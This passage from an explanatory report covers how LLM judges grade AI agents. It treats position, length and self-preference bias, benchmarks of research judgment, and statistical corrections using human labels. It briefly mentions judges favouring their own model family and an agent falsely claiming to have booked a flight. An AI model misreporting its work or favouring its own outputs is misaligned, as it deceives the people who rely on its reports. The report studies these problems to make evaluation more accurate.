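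| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen had the most repeatable verdicts in the study and also the largest position bias. Both can be true because every judge ran at temperature 0, where a model chooses its most likely output. A judge swayed by the order of the answers will therefore nearly always give the same verdict when it sees them in that order again.

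Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen, but its position bias was only 0.020, so its changes must have favoured the two positions about equally. Such inconsistency adds noise to a leaderboard, whereas Qwen's could move a model up or down if the tester always put that model's answers in the same position. Position bias alone would not reveal Minimax's inconsistency, so it helps to publish the share of changed verdicts as well.

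The order of the answers usually matters more when they are hard to judge. The typical share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench, and for GPT-4o mini it tripled. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in models that normally use it, so some of the judges might do better in ordinary use.

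### Has length bias gone away?

Some early model judges were easy to fool with padding. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the answers. This correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

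Newer judges are probably less biased than those of 2023, but this result is suspiciously close to zero. AlpacaEval's crowdworkers tended to choose the longer reply. If MT-Bench's labellers had even a weaker form of this tendency, a judge that agreed with them would also choose longer answers more often, without any bias of its own. The measure may therefore have missed real effects of length. The researchers also warn that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring the bias. A team using a new judge for AlpacaEval would still be wise to apply the length correction.

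### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. It could badly distort a leaderboard, because the companies that make the most popular judges also make many of the models being ranked.

Model judges may favour their own answers. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias by comparing the win rates that judges and people gave each model. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias was real. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models recognise their own text and favour it.

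Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. Suppose a judge chooses its own answer over a rival's in 70% of comparisons, and careful human reviewers choose the same model's answer in 65%. Bias can then explain only the remaining 5 percentage points. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with "gold" judgments, which stand in for the answers' true quality, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

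A judge's mistakes can also look like bias towards its own answers. A judge that can't solve a maths problem may vote for its own wrong answer over another model's correct one because it can't tell which is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore also measures how often the judge votes for wrong answers from another model of similar ability. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for the other model's 55% of the time, its self-preference is 5 percentage points.

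Controls of this kind can change the conclusion. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores that ten judges gave to their own work and to other models' work. Three scored their own significantly higher: Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.51. Two scored their own significantly lower: Grok 4.3 by 0.67 points and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 0.90. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. However, telling a judge who had written a text did bias its scores, sometimes up and sometimes down, which is a good reason to remove names before judging.

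Two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave at least 81% of their ratings to two neighbouring scores. They barely distinguished good work from bad, so they could hardly have shown a preference.

There is stronger evidence that judges favour models from the same family, such as an older model from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier research that found this preference even after adjusting for answer quality. Other studies found that judges favour models that behave similarly to them, regardless of developer. Familiarity may be the cause, since some researchers have linked self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. Models in the same family were often trained on similar data, and their answers probably resemble what the judge would have written.

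When a judge gives a related model a higher score, that is weak evidence of bias unless someone has checked the quality of the answers separately. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison. This is easy when a team tests two small open models, but hardly possible on a leaderboard that includes every major developer.

### GDPval: judging professional work

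GDPval uses work that is longer than chat replies and harder for most people to judge, including documents, spreadsheets and slides. The work took a professional seven hours on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work an experienced professional produced in response. Specialists in the same occupation compare a model's work with the professional's without being told which is which. In the original tests, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

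The specialists may sometimes have guessed who had done the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Because each comparison took more than an hour, OpenAI also trained a model to make them. This grader agreed with the specialists 66% of the time, while the specialists agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI describes the grader as only five percentage points below human agreement. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, though, the grader was 16 points above chance and the specialists were 21 points above it, so the grader's margin over chance was about a quarter smaller.

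The direction of the grader's errors matters more than their number. Suppose specialists prefer a model's work to a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, and the grader agrees with the specialists in 66% of them. If half of the grader's errors favour the model and half favour the professional, the model's win rate stays at 47.6%. But if the grader wrongly prefers the model in 20% of all comparisons and the professional in 14%, the win rate rises to 53.6%, and the model appears to do better than the professionals.

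This is a particular concern for OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI also developed the grader. A preference for familiar work could raise their win rates without much lowering the overall agreement rate of 66%, so the grader needs a separate check for each developer's models.

Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human specialists and say that the grader cannot fully replace them. OpenAI made the grader available for the 220 published tasks, but doesn't provide automated results for all of them because of the grader's limitations. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval with a model judge instead of specialists. This makes it practical to test new models as they come out, but any systematic preference of the judge directly affects the ranking.

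### Judgments that experts find hard

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a task that even specialists find difficult. No one can look up the answer, so the benchmark uses the opinions of experienced researchers as its standard.

The team started with 93 human-written proposals and used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer the questions that might have motivated them. Claude then wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 such questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

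Before the discussions, researchers agreed with members of the other pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when the team kept only judgments made after the discussion and with strong confidence. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that also differ by at least two points in one researcher's scores. The team estimates that other researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

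Misreading caused 17% of the disagreements, and discussion can correct that. Other disagreements were harder to resolve. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. A judge can't match both researchers when they disagree for reasons like these.

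The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 was barely above chance and the others were not reliably above it. Testing so many models also makes a high top score more likely. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average.

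Fable 5 showed some sign of doing more than guessing. When it spent more effort on reasoning, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% at comparing two proposals and from 46% to 58% at scoring one at a time. No other model improved with extra reasoning in both formats.

Baig and colleagues found two likely reasons for the poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs with the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so this means about three more correct judgments.

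Models do much better when the weaker proposal has a definite flaw. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the plans of published machine-learning experiments and made a copy of each with one methodological error. A model had to pick the sounder version with the pair shown in both orders. Claude Opus 5, which did no better than chance on TASTE, reached 77.9% accuracy on these 1,858 pairs. A human check of a sample suggests that about 14% of the pairs are invalid, so some of its apparent errors may not be real mistakes. Models still often chose the flawed plan when it looked more specific, transparent or conventional.

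*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments when they can see the results, whereas the previous two benchmarks test whether a model can judge a written plan. On eight research tasks, a model designed one experiment after another and a separate coding agent ran them. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

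The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a low score on TASTE doesn't prove poor research judgment. A model may be bad at predicting what ten researchers will prefer and still choose productive experiments. When outcomes are available, they are a better standard than opinions. But TasteVal allows up to 120 hours for each attempt, and many safety proposals concern future AI systems that nobody can test yet.

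### Do swapping, panels and rubrics help?

The best-established remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise call a tie. This removes the advantage of the favoured position, but it doubles the number of judgements and can leave many comparisons undecided. Under this rule, Qwen 3 8B would have no clear verdict on more than a third of JudgeBench. Swapping also can't help a judge that can't identify the better answer. TASTE averages each model's verdicts over both orders, and most of the scores are still near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

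The benefits of adding examples of good judgments to the prompt are less certain. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs without examples and 77.5% with three, but the examples made each verdict four times as expensive. The researchers weren't sure that the verdicts were more accurate. On TASTE, examples helped some models and not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like.

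A reference answer helps a model judge when a question has a correct solution. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases, including on problems it could solve by itself, because the answers in the prompt misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced the errors to 6, but a judge that has already seen a wrong solution often copies the mistake. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate step, without seeing the other answers, and then used its solution as a reference, it made only 3 errors.

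Panels of judges can correct errors that their members don't share. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of diverse models instead of a single judge. The potential benefit is easy to calculate. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and all make the same errors, a panel of them is still right only 80% of the time and costs three times as much as one judge. Real panels fall between this case and one where the judges' errors are independent. The six judges that assessed tool calls in AgentJudgeBench were close to the shared-error case, since combining them brought no improvement.

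A panel also dilutes self-preference. If one judge in a panel of five raises the win rate of its own family by 10 points and the other four are neutral, the average rises by only 2 points. This is still unfair to developers with no judge on the panel. It is better to leave a judge out whenever a related model is competing, as Auto-Arena does, although different panels then judge different models.

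A rubric lists what the judge should look for, which is useful when the judge's idea of quality differs from the user's. On TASTE, most models did better with the researchers' rubric than without it, and Fable 5's accuracy rose from 46% to 60%. But the models still gave too much weight to the original question, despite a warning in the rubric. *Who Judges Matters* also cites a 2026 study in which judges favoured their own model family even when they marked answers against a rubric.

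Since none of these remedies is certain to work, Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum set of checks before relying on a judge: report kappa as well as raw agreement, swap the order of the answers to measure position bias, repeat each comparison at least three times, and test on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. These checks would have exposed Qwen's position bias and Llama's trouble with difficult questions. They don't test for self-preference, and a judge could pass all of them and still misread an airline's payment records. Finding that kind of error requires some human labels from the airline's own runs.

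## How can a few human labels correct an automatic evaluator?

The human labels that reveal a judge's errors can also correct its scores. The judge marks every run, people mark a random sample of the same runs, and a formula combines the two sets of marks. The sample shows how the judge tends to err, and the judge's other marks add information about runs that nobody has read. The combined estimate can be more precise than one from the human labels alone, without the judge's bias.

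### Correcting one success rate

The oldest correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unsuccessful runs that it fails.

Suppose the airline's judge passes 40% of 1,000 runs. People label another 200 runs, drawn at random from the same test, and the judge marks those too:

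| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say success | 63 | 13 | 76 |
| People say failure | 19 | 105 | 124 |
| Total | 82 | 118 | 200 |

The judge's sensitivity is 63/76, or 0.83, and its specificity is 105/124, or 0.85. Its passes among the 1,000 runs are a mixture of real successes and failures that it let through. If θ is the true success rate:

share passed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

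Solving this for θ gives the correction:

θ = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

θ = (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.68 = 0.37

The agent therefore succeeded in about 37% of the runs, or about 368 of 1,000. The judge would pass 305 of those successes and 95 of the 632 failures, which adds up to the 400 passes it reported.

Precision is a poor substitute for specificity here because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. This judge's precision is about 76% for an agent with a 37% success rate but only 38% for one with a 10% success rate, even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both agents.

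The judge's mistakes also make agents look more alike than they are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overrates agents below a certain success rate and underrates those above it. For the airline's judge, that rate is 47%. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time would score 22%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score 69%.

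Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be close to zero or higher than the uncorrected one.

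Much of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had a false positive. The corrected figure would have been 5.6% with no false positives and an impossible −1% with two. An agent that rarely succeeds creates the same problem, because a few false passes can outnumber its real successes.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses the 200 labels only to learn the judge's error rates. It ignores the fact that 38% of the labelled runs succeeded, which is itself an estimate of the agent's success rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from that estimate and uses the judge to adjust it:

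estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other runs − judge's rate on the sample)

In the original version, λ is 1. The judge passed 41% of the sample and 40% of the other runs, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly too many successes. The estimate is therefore 38 + (40 − 41), or 37%.

A poor judge can add more noise than information. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) therefore choose λ in *PPI++* according to how well the judge predicts the human labels. When λ is 0, the formula ignores the judge. They find the method essentially never worse than using the human labels alone, although the supporting theory assumes large samples.

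Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the uncertainty of each method. Applied to the airline's invented numbers, they produce these results:

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40.0% | ±3.0 points, ignoring the judge's bias |
| 200 human labels alone | 38.0% | ±6.7 points |
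| Sensitivity and specificity | 36.8% | ±8.7 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 37.0% | ±6.3 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.55) | 37.5% | ±5.3 points |

The judge alone has the smallest margin, but that margin covers only the luck of which runs were in the test.

Correcting the judge's scores for its sensitivity and specificity gives a wider margin of error than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does better, with about the same precision as 320 human labels would give without a judge. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is also more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples.

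### How good does the judge have to be?

The older correction gives a better estimate than using the same human labels directly only if the judge is quite accurate. Lee and colleagues calculate the required accuracy for a judge that recognises successes and failures equally well and can mark an unlimited number of runs. Even in the most favourable case, where the agent succeeds half the time, the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the correction helps for agents with success rates between 17% and 83%.

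None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini already met it. A judge can therefore be worth using on one set of tasks but not another.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests using the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's to decide whether a judge is good enough for PPI. A value of at least 0.4 makes the judge worthwhile, and a value below 0.2 means it is too poor to use. The airline's judge, at 0.44, only just qualifies. Arawjo's software also does not produce statistics from fewer than 15 human labels.

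A judge's scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. Many researchers report high agreement and then run significance tests on the judge's raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect" by many common measures. This is probably because an accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system can look statistically significant.

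### Estimating the gap between two agents

Developers usually want to know how much better one agent is than another. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, apply the same idea directly to the gap. For a random sample of tasks, people label both agents' runs. Each task then counts as 1 if only agent A succeeded, −1 if only agent B succeeded, and 0 if both had the same result. The average is A's lead, and the estimator is:

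estimated gap = people's gap on the sample + β × (judge's gap on all tasks − judge's gap on the sample)

Here are some invented results for two versions of the airline's agent:

| | 50 sampled tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead according to people | 12 points | Unknown |
| A's lead according to the judge | 16 points | 10 points |

A's lead under the judge was larger in the sample than on the full set, so the sample probably contained too many tasks that suit A. With a weight β of 0.5, A's estimated lead is 12 + 0.5 × (10 − 16), or 9 points.

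Suppose a different judge favours A's writing style and adds 5 points to A's lead everywhere. The judge's gaps would be 21 points on the sample and 15 on all tasks. The difference is still −6, so the estimate is still 9 points. A constant error cancels because the formula uses the judge only to compare the sample with the full set. Errors that vary unpredictably from task to task don't cancel, so they make the judge less useful.

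The weight, β, comes from a regression on the 50 labelled pairs. A β of 0.5 means that when the judge's verdict moves one point in A's favour, people's verdict moves half a point on average. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to people's, β will be close to zero and the estimate will stay close to 12.

The airline would need human labels for 100 runs, two for each sampled task. At the same price per run as before, these would cost $1,750, compared with $10,500 for labeling all 600 runs, one for each version on each of the 300 tasks.

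### The same runs with different leads

Wang and colleagues tested the method on expert-labeled web-agent runs from AgentRewardBench. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Qwen2.5-VL on 300 shared tasks. Three models served as judges, each given the agent's actions and reasoning along with one or more screenshots.

The judges answered two versions of the question. In one, they had to say whether the agent had probably succeeded, and choose the likelier answer if the record didn't settle it. In the other, they had to say whether the record supported success. Claude's lead shrank in every setting:

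| Judge | Screenshots | Lead if success was likely | Lead if success was recorded | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Last one | 8.33 | 1.33 | 7.00 (3.67 to 10.50) |
| Astra | Up to three | 7.00 | 3.33 | 3.67 (0.50 to 7.00) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Last one | 6.00 | 4.83 | 1.17 (−2.33 to 4.83) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up to three | 7.17 | 3.83 | 3.33 (0.17 to 6.67) |
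| Kimi K2.5 | Last one | 9.50 | 7.50 | 2.00 (−1.17 to 5.33) |

The fall from 8.33 to 1.33 points is the most dramatic of the five reductions, and two of the five could be due to chance. The agents' work was the same in every case, so one instruction in the judge's prompt could have changed someone's decision about whether Claude was worth a higher price.

A further test, in which Astra could also answer "unresolved", helps explain the change. Astra found recorded success at almost the same rate for both agents, 14.3% for Claude and 13.0% for Qwen, but left 23.2% of Claude's runs unresolved, compared with 12.7% of Qwen's. Much of Claude's apparent lead therefore came from runs that had probably succeeded but whose records were inconclusive.

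Better records can settle some of these cases. In one task, a user asked for a "Development Laptop (PC)", and the confirmation page listed a Dell XPS 13. Astra marked Qwen's purchase as wrong and gave the point to Claude. The researchers then added an archived product page showing that both names referred to the same laptop, and Astra judged that both agents had probably succeeded. In another task, extra evidence revealed a real difference that the judge had missed.

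### Two better scores and a worse gap

It might seem safer to correct each agent's score and then subtract one from the other. Wang and colleagues tried this with the sensitivity and specificity correction, using separate error rates for each agent. They took the benchmarks' own programmatic rewards as the correct results. These are the errors in percentage points when Astra judged whether success was recorded, using the last screenshot:

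| | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's success rate | −6.50 | −1.52 |
| Claude's success rate | −5.83 | +5.37 |
| Claude's lead | +0.67 | +6.89 |

The correction made both scores more accurate, but the error in the difference between them grew tenfold. Before the correction, Astra's scores for both agents were too low by similar amounts, so the errors mostly cancelled when the researchers subtracted one score from the other. Afterwards, one score was too low and the other too high. This didn't happen in every setting, but it shows that more accurate individual scores don't guarantee a more accurate comparison.

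The result also depends on what counts as correct. Claude's lead was 0.67 points according to the programmatic rewards and 10.67 according to the human experts' labels. Astra's uncorrected estimate of 1.33 points was within 0.7 points of the programmatic figure but more than 9 points below the human one. The 8.33-point estimate from the other question was much closer to the human figure.

No statistical method can show which of those standards is right. The human labels are probably the better guide to whether the agents did what users asked, because the benchmarks' rules missed nearly half of the successes that experts recognised. An estimator calibrated on the programmatic rewards would reproduce those omissions.

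### What 50 labelled pairs can add

To test the paired estimator, the researchers repeatedly drew 50 of the 300 tasks at random, ignored the other human labels, and compared the results with the full set of labels. Across ten combinations of judge, question and screenshots, the estimator's mean squared error was 16.9% to 36.9% lower than when using the 50 labelled pairs alone.

This gain is useful but modest. With only 300 tasks to sample from, it is roughly equivalent to labelling 58 to 72 pairs instead of 50. It also requires the extra step of having the judge mark all 600 runs.

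A sample of 50 was often too small to establish which agent was better, even though the human labels showed a lead of more than 10 points. The 95% confidence interval identified Claude as the leader in 41% of samples without a judge and in about 48% to 62% with one. The intervals contained the right answer 94.2% to 94.7% of the time, so the extra precision from using a judge didn't come from making the intervals too narrow.

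Fitting the weight was usually better than setting it to 1, except in the two settings where Astra judged whether success was recorded. When the researchers added GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the method also improved on labels alone for every pair of agents. All these runs came from one collection of web tasks, so the gain might differ for other kinds of agent.

### Modelling the bias of many judges

The methods so far need human labels for each agent under test. In *Beyond Consensus*, a team led from the National University of Singapore (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this by learning how judges err when assessing a few models and applying the result to new ones. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students, and the same 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid.

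People had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and five of these sets took an estimated 200 hours to label. Most of the judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity). Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

Such a judge can barely distinguish good models from slightly worse ones. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, it would approve 94.5% of the feedback from a model that is right 93% of the time and 93.3% from one that is right 87% of the time. The models' accuracy differs by 6 points, but their approval rates would differ by little more than 1 point.

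A majority vote of all 14 judges didn't solve this, because most of them made the same mistake. The vote's largest error on the six labelled models was 14.8 percentage points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

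Their more ambitious method was a regression that estimates the quality of every model and the biases of every judge together. It predicts the share of model *i*'s feedback that judge *j* will approve:

P_ij = g_i × sensitivity_j + (1 − g_i) × (1 − specificity_j)

Here g_i is the share of the model's feedback that is valid. This is the same equation as in the airline example, but it now applies to 14 models and 14 judges at once. The regression estimates 42 unknowns from 196 approval rates. It fits values that predict those rates well, with a penalty for departing from the human labels where they exist.

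Labels are needed to distinguish the judges' shared leniency from high-quality feedback. With no labelled sets, the largest error on the test models was 15.8 points. With one set, the regression matched the best voting method, and with five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

Jain and colleagues call this a twofold improvement on the best vote, but the comparison seems to favour the regression. Calibrating on five of the six labelled sets left only one model for testing each time, so the regression's 1.2 points is an average of errors on single models, while the vote's 2.8 points is its largest error across six.

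The six models were also of similar quality, so guessing that each one matched the average of the other five, without using any judge, would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression did better, but a test on models that varied more in quality would be much more convincing.

The method also assumes that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since a judge may miss some models' mistakes more often than others'.

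### When the labels can mislead

The accuracy of a correction depends on which runs are labelled. If the airline labels only runs that led to complaints, it will measure how the judge errs on unhappy customers and apply that correction to everyone. Standard PPI also doesn't allow for favouring runs on which the judge seems unsure because they look the most informative. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer methods that allow for such selection, but most existing work assumes that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results.

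The labels also have to be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when annotators make mistakes, the estimated sensitivity and specificity describe how well the judge agrees with the annotators, not how often it is correct. A further correction is possible if the annotators' error rates are known and their errors are independent of the judge's. The errors would not be independent if, for example, both accepted an agent's false claim that it had booked a flight. In that case, checking the booking database would be a better use of the annotators' time than adding more labels of the same kind.

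When the agent changes, it is safest to label some of the new agent's runs. Suppose the airline's 200 labels came from an older agent that succeeded 60% of the time. The judge would have underrated that agent by about 4 points, so PPI would add 4 points to the judge's 40% score for the new agent and give 44%, when the true rate is 37%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give the right answer, because it doesn't assume that the two agents succeed equally often. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its wider margins of error.

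But that correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption on exam questions using J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using the judge's error rates on one model's answers for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

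In Fiedler's simulations, a correction with shared error rates could also be less accurate than no correction. The formula divides by J, so when J is small, a slight difference in error rates between the two models causes a large error in the estimated gap. Confirming that the error rates match requires labels for both models, so sharing the rates saves fewer labels.

A new judge also needs a new calibration, but this takes less work because the old human labels remain valid and the new judge only has to mark the same runs. However, if developers have used those labels to choose the judge or improve its prompt, it will probably look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, and the airline will need fresh labels to measure the difference.

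## Do automatic scores measure general agent ability?

Human labels can make the airline agent's score more accurate, but the score still measures only how well the agent changes flights. Using it as evidence about hotel bookings, software repairs or office work in general raises a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability that people claim it measures. For example, a spelling test has low construct validity as a test of writing, even if it is marked perfectly.

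### What a claim of general ability needs

Evidence of general ability has to come from varied tasks. The airline's 200 requests all involve one company's rules and one booking system, so an agent could do well just by handling that system's quirks. Another 2,000 requests of the same kind would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't show how well the agent does other work.

Scores also have to predict performance on tasks that developers haven't used to train or tune their agents. Otherwise a high average may only reflect training on the tested tasks. In the MINDGAMES competition, for example, a small model outranked GPT-5 agents after training on the competition's games.

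A company buying a complete agent only needs to know how that agent performs. But supporting a claim about the underlying model requires results from several scaffolds, as Hardy and colleagues' analysis showed.

### Suites and shared leaderboards

AgentBench, which a team led from Tsinghua University released in 2023, was an early attempt to test models on varied tasks. Its eight interactive environments include operating systems, databases, games and household tasks (Yehudai et al.).

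The developers wanted one overall score, but the environments differed greatly in difficulty. They therefore divided each model's score in an environment by the average score of all the models tested there, then averaged the results across environments. If the average was 5% in one environment and 40% in another, a model would get 2 points for scoring 10% in the first or 80% in the second.

The developers fixed these divisors for later models. In this example, the first environment can contribute up to 20 points (100 / 5), but the second can contribute at most 2.5 (100 / 40). A strong new model's overall score would therefore depend mostly on the environments where the 2023 models scored lowest.

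The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the project behind Kapoor and colleagues' $40,000 collection of 21,730 runs, brings together existing benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It runs them all with shared software so that differences in how each team sets up a benchmark don't affect the results. The tests run in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines.

A higher reasoning setting usually costs more, but it lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. Listing costs next to accuracy also changes how a ranking looks. For example, GAIA's two leaders were nearly equal in accuracy but far apart in cost.

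HAL doesn't fully separate a model's effect on scores from its scaffold's. Yehudai and colleagues point out that HAL can't run the same scaffold in every benchmark's environment, so a model that does better at coding than at web browsing may have had a better coding scaffold. Two newer frameworks, Harbor and Exgentic, provide a common protocol to solve this.

Another approach is to write tasks that each require many skills. GAIA did this with questions, and its successor, Gaia2, does it with a simulated phone that has email, messaging and a calendar. Agents in Gaia2 have to deal with ambiguous requests, time limits and other agents.

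### How a composite index works

Composite indices, such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, reduce many benchmarks to one number. In November 2026, that index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

The simplest composite is a weighted average, and the weights can decide who wins. Here are two agents with invented scores:

| | Coding | Web tasks | Customer service | Equal weights | Half the weight on coding |
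|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Agent B | 60 | 65 | 67 | 64 | 63 |

Agent B leads with equal weights, but agent A leads when coding counts for half. Both calculations are valid. A software company might reasonably use the one that favors coding, while the airline should probably ignore both and look at the customer service score.

Choosing which benchmarks to include in an index also determines how much weight each skill gets. An index that averages five coding tests and one customer-service test gives coding five-sixths of the weight, even though each test counts equally.

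The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on the same scale:

expected score = logistic[slope × (ability − difficulty)]

The slope determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

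Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 120 and 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model P has only taken the easier one and model Q only the harder one. Rearranging the formula gives their abilities:

ability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

| | Benchmark | Score | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | Easier (120) | 95% | 120 + ln(0.95 / 0.05) / 0.1 = 149.4 |
| Model Q | Harder (150) | 60% | 150 + ln(0.60 / 0.40) / 0.1 = 154.1 |

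Q ranks higher despite its lower percentage. Bowne-Anderson explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that not every model therefore has to take every benchmark. Anthropic used its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, to assess Claude Mythos Preview.

The method derives benchmark weights from the data instead of having people pick them, giving more influence to benchmarks with steeper slopes. But people still choose the benchmarks, and the scale has no natural unit. For a sense of scale, Epoch AI's analysis found that leading models improved in an average year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

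Small gaps on the index are weak evidence that one model is better than another. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a model rated two points lower could easily be as good.

### Is there one underlying ability?

An index that gives each model a single score makes most sense if one ability explains most of the differences between models. Researchers test this by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. If they do, factor analysis, a statistical technique, can summarise these correlations with a small number of underlying factors.

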